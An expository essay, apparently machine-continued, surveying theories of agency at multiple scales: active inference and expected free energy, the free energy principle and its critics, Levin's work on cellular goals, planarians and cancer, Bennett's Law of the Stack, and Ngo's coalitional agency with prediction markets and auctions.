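Bayes' rule gives the best belief, 31%. Its free energy, 1.35, equals the surprise of seeing flat dough, which is −ln 0.26 because Maya's model gave flat dough a probability of 26%. No belief can have a lower free energy. So an agent that can't apply Bayes' rule exactly can instead try simple beliefs and keep the one with the lowest free energy.

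### Expected free energy

Variational free energy scores beliefs about something that has already happened. To choose an action, the agent needs to score outcomes that it hasn't seen yet. It does this with a *target distribution* T(o), which gives a high probability to the observations it prefers. The *expected free energy* of an action a is

G(a) = −E[ln T(o)] − E[D(P(s | o, a) ‖ P(s | a))]

The first term is how surprising the outcome would be, on average, to an agent that expected to get what it prefers. The second subtracts the *information gain*, which is how much the agent expects its beliefs about the hidden state to change. The agent picks the action with the lowest total.

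Suppose Maya has a market stall for one day in a town she doesn't know. She thinks people there are equally likely to prefer rye or white bread. A mixed selection sells out 60% of the time whatever they prefer. A stall with only rye sells out 90% of the time if they prefer rye and 10% if they prefer white. Her target distribution gives selling out a probability of 80%, so selling out has a surprise of 0.22 and having bread left over 1.61.

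| | Mixed selection | Only rye |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of selling out | 60% | 50% |
| Expected surprise | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Information gain | 0 | 0.37 |
| Expected free energy | 0.78 | 0.55 |

Maya sells only rye because she will then be 90% sure what the town prefers, even though this makes her less likely to sell out. She does so even if she will never come back. An expected utility maximizer who cared only about selling out would accept the lower chance only if she could use the information later, whereas under expected free energy the information is valuable in itself. If Maya's target for selling out were above about 97.5%, she would choose the mixed selection instead.

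The total also equals *risk* plus *ambiguity*. Risk is the divergence between the observations the agent predicts and those it prefers, and ambiguity is the average uncertainty about what it will observe, given the hidden state. The mixed selection has a risk of 0.10 and an ambiguity of 0.67, while selling only rye has a risk of 0.22 and an ambiguity of 0.33.

### From predictions back to utilities

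We can turn any utility function U into a target distribution T by making T(o) proportional to exp(U(o)). Then ln T(o) is the utility minus a constant, and the first term of G is the negative expected utility plus that constant. If every action offers the same amount of information, the action with the lowest expected free energy is the one with the highest expected utility. *Factorised Active Inference for Strategic Multi-Agent Interactions* (Ruiz-Serra, Sweeney and Harré, 2025) uses this conversion to turn game payoffs into preferences.

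However, the conversion gives meaning to the units of utility, which are arbitrary in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory. Maya's target of 80% corresponds to a utility difference of ln 4, or 1.39, between selling out and having bread left over. Quadrupling this difference would not change the choices of an expected utility maximizer, but it raises Maya's target to 99.6% and makes her switch to the mixed selection. A target distribution therefore also encodes how much an agent will give up for information.

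### Does active inference contain expected utility theory?

*Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues, 2024) claims that active inference "englobes" the principles of expected utility theory. It derives expected free energy from physical assumptions about large agents such as people, in particular that they respond deterministically to their environment. It adds that any reinforcement learning algorithm meeting these assumptions behaves like an active inference agent with some implicit predictions and preferences. This last claim is weaker than it sounds, because predictions and preferences can be chosen to fit the algorithm's behaviour, just as some utility function can be found to fit any behaviour.

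In *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*, Kuhn (2025) tests the claim on cases that include two mazes supporters of active inference had used to show its advantages. In each maze, a reward lies in the left or right arm, a penalty lies in the other, and a cue at the bottom reveals which is which. The agent has two moves. In the first maze, it can't leave an arm once it has entered, and the supporters reported that an expected utility agent ignores the cue. Kuhn replies that an expected utility maximizer checks the cue if it compares whole plans, because guessing gives an expected reward of ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0, while checking the cue first gives 1.

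In the second maze, from Da Costa and colleagues, the agent can leave a bad arm and go to the other one. Guessing now gives a total reward of 2 or 0 with equal probability, and checking the cue gives 1 for certain. An agent whose utility equals its reward is indifferent. But if its utility is the square root of its reward, guessing has an expected utility of only 0.71, compared with 1 for checking, so it checks the cue. Economists have used such curved utility functions since the eighteenth century, so Kuhn's answer relies on an established idea.

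His own example is a paraglider choosing between two mountains. The paraglider has a 0.6 probability of reaching the top of the first, which is 1 km high, and a 0.4 probability of reaching the top of the second, which is 1.5 km high. Failure on either means ending up in a chasm at height 0. Both choices have an expected height of 0.6 km and are equally uncertain, so an active inference agent whose preferences are based on height is indifferent between them. An expected utility maximizer can prefer the safer or the riskier mountain, depending on the shape of its utility function.

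But this shows less than it seems to, because if we based the target distribution on the square root of the height, the active inference agent would prefer the safer mountain too. Kuhn may be right that this choice is hard to reconcile with the physical philosophy behind active inference, but the mathematics allows it.

A difference in the other direction is harder to remove, because an active inference agent can prefer a lottery to every one of its possible results. Suppose an agent's target is tea half the time and coffee half the time, and it always sees which it gets. Tossing a coin for the drink matches the target perfectly and has a risk of 0, while either drink for certain has a risk of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. So the agent prefers the toss. As with Alice and Bob's toss for ten cakes, no utility function over the outcomes can produce this preference. The agent approaches expected utility maximization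 as a limiting case, when its preferences become so strong that information and variety hardly affect its choices.

Kuhn connects the theories through *bounded rationality*. His bounded agent maximizes expected utility minus a penalty for deliberation, which he measures by how far the agent's probabilities move from their initial values. If the agent sees the state of the world directly, its objective can take the same form as expected free energy. Otherwise, expected free energy also includes ambiguity, which the bounded agent's objective omits. At the market, the bounded agent would consider only risk and choose the mixed selection, while the active inference agent sells only rye.

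### Four formulas for expected free energy

*Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (Champion, Bowman and colleagues) examines whether the four formulas for expected free energy in the literature all follow from one definition. The first is expected surprise minus information gain and the second is risk plus ambiguity, both given above. The third measures risk by comparing predicted and preferred *states* instead of observations. The fourth rewrites the third with an entropy term that rewards an agent for keeping its options open. The paper shows that the first two are always equal, as are the last two, and that the second pair is never lower than the first.

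The literature has a derivation for risk over states, which starts by assuming that the agent will reach the states it prefers. But minimizing that quantity doesn't in general minimize the two formulas based on observations. If we start from risk over observations instead, we can recover all four formulas, two of them only as upper bounds, but the only justification for that starting point is that it seems reasonable. So far, no definition both has a derivation and recovers all four formulas.

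The two kinds of preference can also conflict. Suppose the light on Maya's oven shows the right state, hot or cold, only 60% of the time, and Maya would like it to show "hot" 80% of the time. Even if the oven were always hot, the light would show "hot" only 60% of the time. Solving for the preferred states that would produce 80% gives 2 for hot and −1 for cold, which are not valid probabilities.

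Champion and colleagues leave open whether the choice of formula affects behaviour, but the oven example suggests that it can. Suppose Maya's target is for the oven to be hot 90% of the time, and she can keep it hot either always or 75% of the time. The ambiguity is the same for both options, so each formula favours the one with the lower risk. The risk over states is 0.105 for always and 0.092 for 75%, so that formula favours 75%. The risk over observations is 0.0008 for always and 0.0018 for 75%, so the other formula favours always.

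These results also weaken the idea that perception and action follow one equation. Perception lowers variational free energy, while planning lowers expected free energy. Champion and colleagues stress that these are very different quantities. Friston and colleagues have found conditions under which the two formulas agree, but those conditions require almost no random noise between the world and the senses.

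### Markov blankets and nesting

This account doesn't depend on what the agent is made of, but applying it to both cells and companies requires a general way to say where an agent ends. Theorists use a *Markov blanket*, a set of variables that separates a system's internal states from external ones. *An Active Inference Model of Collective Intelligence* (Kaufmann, Gupta and Taylor, 2021) divides the blanket into *sensory states*, through which external states affect internal ones, and *active states*, through which internal states affect external ones. Once we know the blanket's states, the internal states should give us no further information about the external ones. For a company's head office, the sensory states might be sales figures and invoices, and the active states might be orders and price lists.

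The argument for nesting starts from the *free energy principle*, which holds that if a system keeps its blanket intact by exchanging energy or matter with its surroundings and staying within a typical range of states, its internal states will appear to minimize variational free energy. Cells have blankets, and if many cells together maintain one around the whole body, the principle applies to the body as well, and by the same reasoning to a company or a country. Parts and wholes would then follow the same law, as Ngo requires.

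The argument depends on the group having a blanket. *As One and Many* (2024) states that a collective of active inference agents can form a larger agent with its own generative model *if* it maintains a group-level blanket. Maya's company has offices and accounts that separate it from its customers, but a bakery that she and a friend run from their kitchens may not. And from a blanket we can infer only that the group has some model. A law relating parts to wholes would have to specify which model the group has, given the models of its members.

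### Free energy in groups

Kaufmann and colleagues simulated pairs of agents looking for food in a line of 60 cells. One agent could sense its surroundings well and the other very badly. Each had a private target and one it shared with its partner. The researchers varied whether the weak agent could infer its position from its partner's behaviour and whether both agents ignored their private targets, and ran each of the four combinations 180 times.

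Learning from its partner helped the weak agent but didn't seem to lower the group's free energy. Pursuing only the shared target did lower it, but the weak agent did worse than when it could learn from its partner. The pair did best at both the individual and group levels when it had both abilities. Kaufmann and colleagues take this as evidence that a group's intelligence can emerge from its members without outside incentives.

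But they assigned the shared targets and defined the group's free energy themselves. They treated many pairs as one system whose model assigns high probability to every agent being close to its food. Agents that find their food therefore lower the group's free energy almost by definition. The group takes no actions of its own in the simulation. The study shows that one can write down a model for a group, but it doesn't derive that model from the members' models.

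Ruiz-Serra and colleagues let the members' goals conflict. In the two-player Stag Hunt, hunters who cooperate catch a stag, worth 4 to each. If only one goes for the stag, that hunter gets 1 and the other, who hunts hares, gets 3. If both hunt hares, they get 2 each. Converting these payoffs into a target distribution gives the following surprises.

| What a hunter does | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
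|---|---|---|
| Hunts stag | 0.44 | 3.44 |
| Hunts hare | 1.44 | 2.44 |

Suppose both hunters hunt hares and each is certain the other will continue. Neither has anything left to learn, so each has an expected free energy of 2.44, for a total of 4.88. A hunter who switched to stag alone would raise their own to 3.44, so neither switches, although switching together would lower the total to 0.88.

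The researchers ran 50 trials in each condition, starting with the game of Chicken and then changing the payoffs to those of a Stag Hunt. Most pairs ended up hunting stags. In groups of three, everyone cooperated in every trial if two hunters were enough to catch the stag, and nobody did if it took all three. But when two were enough at first, the groups built up trust that survived after the requirement rose to three. The researchers conclude that a group doesn't necessarily minimize its summed expected free energy, even when every member is trying to minimize its own.

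A defender of nesting can reply that this sum isn't the free energy of the group as an agent. If three hunters share a Markov blanket, the group's model might predict that they hunt hares, and hunting hares would then fulfil that prediction perfectly. This reply is consistent, but it lets the theorist choose the group's model after seeing what the group did. The result still rules out the simplest law, that the whole minimizes the sum of what its parts minimize.

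### The dispute over the free energy principle

Someone can accept predictive coding as an account of the brain, or build robots that minimize expected free energy, without believing that everything with a stable boundary minimizes free energy. Most of the technical criticism concerns this last claim. The mathematics is hard to check. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) notes that dense presentations have often caused confusion, and its appendix discusses the assumptions and possible limitations at length. Friston commented on an earlier version of *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2020) and published a reply in 2021.

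A blanket made of momentary states tends to fail for systems with a memory, which presumably includes most agents. Suppose demand for bread changes slowly, and head office forecasts it from the average of last month's sales. Demand affects the forecast only through sales, but someone who knows only today's sales can still learn about demand from the forecast, because it contains information about earlier sales. The forecast and demand are therefore independent given the whole history of sales, but not given today's sales alone.

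The philosopher Jelle Bruineberg and his colleagues raise a more basic objection, that Friston and others need extra philosophical assumptions to treat Markov blankets as real boundaries of physical things. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the blankets as a feature of statistical models, where they show which variables a researcher can ignore. Bruineberg and colleagues argue that the mathematics supports only this use. If they are right, the nesting of blankets depends partly on which variables an observer includes, much like the reference frames of Abel and colleagues.

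Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, examined simple linear systems, whose derivations can be checked in detail. They argue that the principle, in its usual form, is uninformative about the behavior of many physical systems. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, say that Aguilera and colleagues found a real ambiguity in the equations but misinterpreted how surprise relates to free energy. Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, concedes that the usual form is inappropriate for certain simple systems. He conjectures that a version about whole paths through time, instead of momentary states, would restore the principle's explanatory power. This version would also suit the sales example, where only the whole history separates head office from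 demand. But because it is still a conjecture, it can't support the claim that the same law already holds for cells and companies.

If the principle is true of everything that persists, we can't predict whether Maya's company will open another branch just from knowing that it minimizes free energy, because a company that closes branches would also minimize free energy, relative to a different model. One sceptic argues that bacteria in a perfectly uniform environment would probably lose any machinery for observing their surroundings, yet would still maintain themselves. A defender could reply that their fixed chemistry embodies a very confident prediction, but if no possible organism could be a counterexample, the principle works more like a definition. Predictions about behaviour have to come from a specific generative model, just as predictions in economics come from specific utility functions.

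Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, respond to the charge that the free energy principle makes everything an agent. They agree that evolution and the weather can look like processes that minimize free energy. But they reserve goals in the fuller sense for systems, such as people but not the weather, that model the consequences of their own actions and so can also minimize *expected* free energy. They offer this distinction as a correction to Levin, who treats goal-directedness as continuous from cells upwards.

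The distinction is sensible, but it means that the law that holds at every level, minimizing variational free energy, doesn't distinguish agents from storms. Describing goals and planning takes a separate law, which holds only for some systems and may not apply to a beta cell. Kulveit told Filan that he wasn't sure whether trying to explain everything with the free energy principle was too ambitious. He compared the field to physics in the 1920s, when people disagreed about which formulations were equivalent, and doesn't regard its untidiness as strong evidence that it is wrong.

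### Conflict between goals

Ngo says he doesn't fully understand active inference, but he objects that it can't describe goals that act strategically against each other within one agent. An active inference model can give a high probability both to Maya's shop and to her holiday, and her actions will then reflect a compromise between them. But these probabilities don't describe how the part of her that wants the holiday might book a nonrefundable flight before she looks at her savings, or how the part that wants the shop might lock the money in an account for a year.

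Ngo thinks such conflicts matter because the biggest obstacle to one goal is often another goal. Any goal that can learn from experience should therefore develop ways to avoid or win these conflicts, and this seems to happen in people. He concludes that a theory that leaves out conflict within an agent can't be scale-free, because it would describe rivalry between two companies but not between two departments of the same company. His own proposal therefore adds a procedure for the goals within an agent to reach decisions.

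A defender could model each of Maya's goals as a separate active inference agent and let them play against each other, as the stag hunters do. Maya would then be the group, and explaining her behaviour would require the missing law for deriving a group's model from its members' models.

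## Goals at every level of a living body

Levin links parts and wholes differently. He argues that cells which share enough signals begin to work towards goals that none of them could pursue alone, such as growing a leg of the right length. He uses "goal" roughly as an engineer would. A system has a goal if it compares the current state of something with a target, or *set point*, and acts to reduce the difference. Maya's beta cells do this with her blood sugar, and a thermostat does it with a room's temperature.

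### The cognitive light cone

On this view, agents differ mainly in the size of the largest goal they can work towards. An agent's *cognitive light cone* extends to the most distant events, in space and time, that it can measure and tries to influence. A tick reacts to what is right next to it and remembers very little. A dog has a good memory, but it can't care about events two weeks from now or several miles away. People sometimes plan decades ahead and for the whole planet. Maya's light cone includes the shop she hopes to open, while a beta cell's may include only the sugar around it over the next few minutes.

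Light cones can overlap, so Maya, her organs and her cells can each have their own. The definition doesn't depend on what an agent is made of, so her company could go on the same diagram.

But an agent can have a large light cone without being capable. A program that predicts a space probe's path years ahead and fires the thrusters to correct it has a far larger cone than a dog, but it can do only one thing. Levin calls the diagram "semi-quantitative" and says it needs much more work. He has no formula for deriving a body's light cone from those of its cells.

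### How cells come to share a goal

All cells maintain a voltage across their membranes. Neighbouring cells can also connect through *gap junctions*, channels that let charged atoms and small molecules pass directly from one cell to the next. One cell's voltage then affects its neighbours', and a pattern of voltages can spread across a tissue and influence which genes its cells switch on. Levin describes these electrical networks of cells as a "cognitive glue". A network can respond to the length of a limb, which no single cell could measure.

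Stress could also spread between cells. Levin defines stress as the difference between current conditions and the best conditions for life. Suppose a cell in the wrong place releases a stress signal that leaks into its neighbours. They become stressed too, even though they are in the right place, and can get relief by letting the misplaced cell move. The cells together correct a mistake in the tissue, although each acts only to lower its own stress.

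When researchers disturb the signals that establish left and right in an early frog embryo, each side becomes "left" or "right" at random. But all the cells on one side take on the same identity, whereas they would form a patchwork if each cell's identity were set independently. Levin takes this as evidence that the group decides as a unit. The result does show that the cells are strongly coupled, but strong coupling doesn't require a goal, since the atoms in a magnet also line up with their neighbours.

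### Cancer as a return to smaller goals

If shared signals enlarge a cell's goals, losing those signals should shrink them. Levin interprets cancer this way. A cell that closes its gap junctions no longer receives the body's signals. It stops helping with the decades-long maintenance of an organ and, like its single-celled ancestors, multiplies and moves to wherever it finds the most food. This may kill the body, and the cell with it, within a year. He insists that healthy cells are just as selfish as cancer cells, but that the self they look after is the whole body.

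This reading predicts that disturbing communication between cells can cause cancer without genetic damage, and that restoring it can prevent cancer. Experiments on tadpoles support both predictions. In genetically normal tadpoles, researchers *depolarized* one group of cells, reducing the voltage across their membranes, and normal pigment cells began to behave like a spreading melanoma. In other tadpoles, researchers *hyperpolarized* cells, increasing this voltage, and human cancer genes that usually cause tumours did not cause them.

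A biologist could describe these results without mentioning goals, by saying that a cell's voltage affects which genes are active and how often the cell divides. But Levin's description suggests a treatment that reconnects cancer cells to their neighbours instead of killing them.

### Flatworms with two heads

The best-known evidence for rewritable goals comes from planarians, flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a thin slice. *Looking for keys in model organisms* (Rorot, 2026) describes an experiment in which Oviedo and colleagues cut off each worm's tail and part of its body, soaked the rest briefly in octanol, which blocks gap junctions, and returned it to ordinary water. In some worms they also cut the nerve cords. Many worms grew a second head, either at the side or where the tail should have been, and some grew a third.

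The treatment didn't alter the worms' DNA, yet its effect lasted. According to *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration*, two-headed worms cut again in plain water regrew two heads, long after the octanol had left their tissues. Drugs that act on voltage also changed the number of heads, with depolarized worms growing two and hyperpolarized worms growing none.

Untreated worms occasionally grow two heads, and critics of a related experiment disputed how rare this is. In reply, *Space travel has effects on planarian regeneration* cites one laboratory's observations of many thousands of worms of the same species over 17 years. Chance seems unlikely to explain an effect that appears in many treated worms and then persists.

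Levin's group thinks the worm's cells store at least part of the target shape in their pattern of voltages, and that the octanol changed that stored target, much as turning a thermostat's dial changes the set temperature without breaking the heater. The result is good evidence that something other than DNA determines which shape the worm rebuilds.

When a two-headed planarian is cut and grows two heads again, that is weaker evidence for a goal, because there is a possible explanation that doesn't involve a target. *Head removal enhances planarian electrotaxis* describes an older electrochemical model in which the brain makes a negatively charged substance that prevents new heads from forming, and the voltage difference between head and tail carries the substance toward the tail. If a treatment left both ends at the same voltage, the substance might not collect at either, and both could grow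 heads. The ends would still have the same voltage after another cut, so two heads would grow again. This explanation is speculative.

After decapitation and a short time in octanol, worms of another species grew heads shaped like those of three other species. *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies* presents a simulation of cells and physical forces that reproduces these changes in shape.

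### Tadpoles that repair their faces

Vandenberg, Adams and Levin (2012), in *Normalized Shape and Location of Perturbed Craniofacial Structures in the Xenopus Tadpole*, studied what happens when facial organs start in the wrong place. They gave tadpoles misshapen faces by disrupting a protein that pumps hydrogen ions across cell membranes, then measured the faces as the animals grew. Some of the defects largely corrected themselves. Levin stresses that the eyes and jaws moved along paths they don't normally take, and stopped once the face was about right. If development were a fixed list of movements, such as "move the eye forward by a millimetre", a misplaced eye would have stayed misplaced, so something in the tissue seems to respond to the error.

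But tadpoles don't correct every defect. In *Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles*, Jones, Fonticella and McLaughlin (2025) exposed embryos to one of two drugs and then moved them to a clean solution. They compared 24 to 30 animals per group with untreated tadpoles, once when the animals began to feed and again when their hind legs began to grow.

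| | After thioridazine | After ivermectin |
|---|---|---|
| Eye shape | Abnormal at first, then normal | Normal at first, then abnormal |
| Angle of the mouth | Abnormal at first, then normal | Abnormal at first, then worse |
| Width of the front jaw cartilage | Improved, but still abnormal | Worse in every animal |

If the cells are aiming for a normal face, the theory has to explain why tadpoles treated with ivermectin move further away from one. Perhaps their cells can't detect the error or can't act on it. Or perhaps the drug changed the target itself, as it may have done in the worms, where it depolarized the cells and produced two heads. Without a separate way to measure the target, a theory of goals can explain both repair and the lack of it. One test would be to restore the normal voltages and see whether repair begins.

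Jones and colleagues looked for differences in the tadpoles' nerves and gene activity. The thioridazine tadpoles had extra nerve branches and much higher activity in a gene involved in remodelling tissue. The ivermectin tadpoles had fewer nerves than normal and only a slight increase in that gene's activity. These differences suggest what to intervene on next, which the goal alone does not. Still, they write that the ivermectin tadpoles fail to "recognize or initiate" the correction, which is close to how Levin speaks.

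### Bennett's law of the stack

In all these cases, the large-scale result depends on cells that can adjust what they do. Michael Timothy Bennett (2024), in *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?*, tries to turn this into a theorem. He treats a system as a stack of layers, such as the cells, organs and whole body of an organism, or the chip, programming language and model of an AI system. In an organism every layer adapts, while in most AI systems only the upper software layers do. He claims that this makes organisms more intelligent, in the sense that they need fewer examples and less energy to adapt. He accepts that language models could count as more intelligent than many organisms if intelligence is measured by performance across tasks.

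In his definitions, a layer's *vocabulary* is a finite list of facts that it can make true. Suppose one of the company's bakeries has three facts in its vocabulary: "we bake rye", "we open on Sunday" and "we offer a discount". A *statement* is any set of these facts that can be true together, including the empty set. A *policy* is a statement that the bakery commits to, and its *completions* are all the statements that contain it. The *weakness* of a policy is the number of its completions, so a weaker policy leaves more options. If the bakery commits only to rye, its policy has four completions, because it can still add Sunday opening, a discount, both or neither.

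The completions then become the vocabulary of the layer above, the company. With four facts to combine, the company can form at most 2⁴ = 16 statements.

| What the bakery's policy fixes | Weakness | Most statements the company can form |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 256 |
| Rye | 4 | 16 |
| Rye and Sunday opening | 2 | 4 |
| All three | 1 | 2 |

A *task* specifies which outputs are correct for which inputs. Its *utility* is the weakness of the weakest policy that gets the task right, minus the number of correct outputs. This differs from the utility in decision theory, since it measures how much room is left for situations that the task doesn't cover. The theorem, which Bennett calls the Law of the Stack, is

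utility above + number of correct outputs above ≤ 2^(weakness of the policy below)

The proof is by counting. The left side is defined as the weakness of the company's weakest correct policy. That policy can't have more completions than the company has statements, and the company has at most 2^(weakness) statements.

This law relates parts to wholes at any pair of neighbouring layers, and most of the other candidates have no such law. But it concerns how much freedom the parts leave the whole, and doesn't determine which goals the whole will have. It also counts equivalent statements separately. When the bakery's policy fixes nothing, the company's 256 statements describe only eight different sets of situations. For example, "rye" together with "rye and Sunday" describes the same situations as "rye and Sunday" alone. The limit is still correct, but it makes the company look much freer than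 it is.

The comparison with computers has a more serious gap, because the theorem requires the lower layer to leave many options open but not to adapt. A processor's instruction set never changes, yet it allows an enormous number of programs. Even a fixed layer with a weakness of only 100 would give a limit of 2¹⁰⁰ for the layer above.

Bennett adds that an organism can change its lower layers to give the higher ones a better vocabulary, which is plausible but doesn't follow from the theorem. He mentions human brain cells in a dish that learned to play the video game Pong from far fewer examples than a learning program, but brain cells differ from that program in many ways. He describes his examples of drone swarms and military units as thought experiments, not empirical proof. His argument also relies on his earlier results that weak policies generalize best.

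Bennett also has a formal analogue of cancer. Suppose one bakery can make rye or white bread, another can make white or sourdough, and their company needs them to sell the same loaf. They can both make white. If head office bans white bread, each can still make something, but they no longer have a common policy and have to split up. In Bennett's account, then, the parts split up because the whole constrains them too tightly, whereas in Levin's a cell leaves the collective because it receives too little information from the body. More instructions from head office might solve Levin's problem but worsen Bennett's, so managers who want to keep a company together would need to know which one they have.

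### Does the word "goal" add anything?

Since Levin defines goals through feedback, an engineer could object that the term "set point" already covers everything he has found. In reply, Levin thinks we should judge a way of describing a system by whether it leads to new predictions and allows better control than rival descriptions do.

His best example may be the developing kidney. Normally about ten cells form the wall of each small tube. When researchers make the cells much larger, a single cell bends around itself to form a tube of the same diameter. The goal "build a tube of this width" covers both cases, while a description of either mechanism covers only one. This comes close to the standard in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, that a goal should reveal what different episodes have in common. But the engineer can say "controller" instead of "agent" and make the same prediction.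 So the objection seems right about words like "self" and "cognition", at least until the light cone predicts something that control theory doesn't.

Rorot warns that reasoning in this field can become circular, because researchers match up agents at different scales partly by stipulation and then carry properties from one scale to another. If they call a voltage pattern a memory because it resembles memory in a brain, they can't then cite it as evidence about how memory works in brains. He thinks the flatworm experiments provide some independent support because the experimenters intervened directly on the signals.

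### Kidneys and natural selection

The kidney is another reason to doubt that agency exists at every level. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* claims that living agents consist of parts that are themselves agents in important ways. But Garrabrant pointed out that a kidney looks less like an independent agent than a cell does. A cell finds food, repairs itself and often reproduces, while a kidney mostly filters blood for the body. Its tubes may have set points, but we can predict the finished organ's behavior well enough from its function, an approach Dennett calls the design stance.

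Wyeth, who made this argument against Ngo, also doubts that agents' need for subagents explains why bodies consist of cells. Doubling a cell's width gives it four times the surface but eight times the volume, so a very large cell couldn't take in food and remove waste fast enough. He expects the parts of a well-integrated organism to become more like gears than agents. A scale-free theory could still be right if its laws predicted which levels have a lot of agency and which have little, but Levin's account doesn't yet do so.

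Natural selection might explain the difference. Cells descend from organisms that had to survive alone, whereas kidneys have never reproduced by themselves. One of Ngo's readers argues that a simple scale-free theory must be incomplete if it leaves out selection. The reader guesses that agents cooperate over about the range at which selection acts on them, and plan about as far ahead as selection takes to replace them. Ants in a colony, for example, are selected together, so they mostly cooperate. Companies can make ten-year investments if no rival could bankrupt them within ten years.

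These predictions don't follow from the light cone. Maya's colleagues can leave for a rival chain, but her cells can't leave her for another body, so we should expect less loyalty from her colleagues, however well head office communicates with them.

Selection could also explain cancer, because a mutant cell that divides faster leaves more descendants within the body, even if they all die when the body does. This explanation can't be complete, since the pigment cells in the depolarized tadpoles changed without any genetic damage. But selection among whole animals could still explain why bodies evolved signals that restrain their cells.

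Levin considers his account compatible with evolutionary ones. He suggests that when cells pursue larger goals together, selection acts less on single cells and more on the group. In that case goals and selection influence each other, and a complete theory would have to describe both. Even that might not be enough to explain human cooperation. Ngo's reader points out that millions of people have worked together to build countries and start space programmes, and thinks that explaining this requires an account of how intelligent agents extend their values beyond the groups in which they evolved.

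## Agents as coalitions of subagents

Levin describes how the parts of an agent might come to share a goal, but parts often keep different goals. In Ngo's *coalitional agency*, subagents with different goals compete and cooperate under agreed procedures. He looks for these procedures both by working out what several expected utility maximizers would agree to if they merged, and by starting with a single active inference agent and protecting it against conflicts between its own goals.

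### Bargaining over how to decide

Suppose Alice and Bob are merging their bakeries. A contract can't cover problems they don't foresee, such as a flour shortage. Maximizing a weighted sum of their utilities would give each a reason to lie, as with the ten cakes. Ngo suggests that they instead bargain over a procedure for making decisions, which would also work for unforeseen problems.

Since subagents can usually learn each other's utilities only by asking, they should prefer an incentive-compatible procedure. Ngo's best-known example is "I cut, you choose". If Alice cuts a cake into two pieces that she values equally, she gets half the cake's value to her whichever piece Bob takes, and Bob gets at least half its value to him.

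But Alice can do better if she knows Bob's tastes. Suppose half the cake is chocolate and half is lemon, Alice likes both equally, and Bob cares only about chocolate. She can put 51% of the chocolate in one piece and the rest of the cake in the other. Bob takes the first piece, and she gets almost three quarters of the cake. So the procedure guarantees each of them a fair minimum, but cutting honestly isn't always Alice's best strategy.

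Ngo lists other simple procedures. Each subagent could control one type of decision, or they could choose at random who decides, vote between two options, or let one subagent pick another to decide. They could choose between these procedures by applying an ordinary bargaining rule, such as Nash's, to the gains each subagent expects. If Alice and Bob expect gains of 6 and 5 from dividing up the decisions and 4 and 7 from choosing at random, multiplying their gains gives Nash products of 30 and 28, so they should divide up the decisions. Ngo doesn't know of much research on this kind of bargaining.

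The merged bakery may then have no beliefs of its own. Suppose Alice controls baking and expects a busy Saturday, while Bob controls staffing and expects a slow one. The bakery makes a large batch and sends half the staff home, and no single belief about Saturday explains both decisions. This resembles the contract Kulveit gave as an example of failure, because the agreement between the agents isn't itself an agent. Ngo thinks more elaborate procedures can solve this problem, and he finds them by starting from active inference.

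### A market for predictions

Ngo defines a subagent of an active inference agent as a cluster of beliefs and goals that are roughly consistent with each other. The clusters get larger as the standard of consistency gets looser, ranging from someone's beliefs and desires about one object to an entire ideology. Maya's wish for a shop and her beliefs about rents and customers could together be one subagent.

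The usual way to combine conflicting predictions is to average them, with more weight on the more confident ones. This gives predictors a reason to exaggerate. Suppose one part of Maya thinks her shop has an 80% chance of making a profit, another thinks the chance is 40%, and both have equal weight. The average is 60%. If the pessimistic part knows the other will say 80%, it can say 0% and bring the average down to the 40% it believes.

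Ngo would replace the average with a prediction market. A share pays £1 if the shop makes a profit and nothing otherwise. At a price of 60p, the optimistic part expects to gain 20p from each share it buys, and the pessimistic part expects to gain 20p from each share it sells. We can then read the market price as Maya's belief. The market also rewards subagents for finding inconsistencies. If shares in "profit" cost 60p and shares in "no profit" cost 50p, a subagent can sell one of each for £1.10 and later pay out exactly £1.

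*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) works out the mathematics of a market like this, in which traders bet on mathematical statements such as "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7". An ideal Bayesian would already know the answer, but a real agent may not have had time to calculate it. The main requirement is that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. So if nobody can efficiently predict distant digits of π, the price of a bet that one of them is a 7 approaches 10p. Prices also become logically consistent in the limit.

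This suits agents that are smaller than their world and can't work out all the consequences of what they know. But the guarantees may take a very long time to have an effect, and Garrabrant and colleagues stress that their algorithm doesn't make decisions. When prices influence decisions, honest trading may also stop being the best strategy. A part of Maya that badly wants a holiday might sell shares in the shop at a loss if the lower price persuades her not to open it.

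### An auction for actions

Ngo thinks choosing actions requires a different mechanism from a market. Someone who expects a plan to succeed can profit from predicting any small part of it, but making the plan succeed requires coordinating every part. If one part of Maya controlled her signature and another controlled her travel, she might sign a lease in the morning and leave for a month in the afternoon. A single plan therefore has to control many actions. Active inference picks the plan with the lowest expected free energy, which Ngo suspects gives subagents a reason to exaggerate the value of their own plans.

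He instead proposes an auction based on *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023). In that paper, an agent faces a long series of decisions, each with a reward between 0 and 1. For every decision, many *hypotheses* each recommend an action and promise a reward. The agent follows the hypothesis that promises the most. That hypothesis pays what it promised and receives the actual reward. No hypothesis can promise more than its current wealth.

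Suppose a hypothesis starts with a wealth of 2 and promises 0.9 each time, but delivers only 0.5. After three wins, its wealth has fallen to 0.8, so it can't promise more than that. If it wins a fourth time by promising 0.8, it has 0.5 left. A hypothesis that promises 0.6 and delivers 0.6 can now outbid it without losing wealth.

Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance, so that a poor one eventually gets another chance. For example, hypothesis number i could receive 1/(n × i²) in round n. Its total allowance grows without limit, but the combined allowance of all the hypotheses in each round shrinks towards zero. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that an agent built this way doesn't overestimate its rewards on average in the long run, and that it keeps rejecting a hypothesis only if the hypothesis's total losses in tests keep growing.

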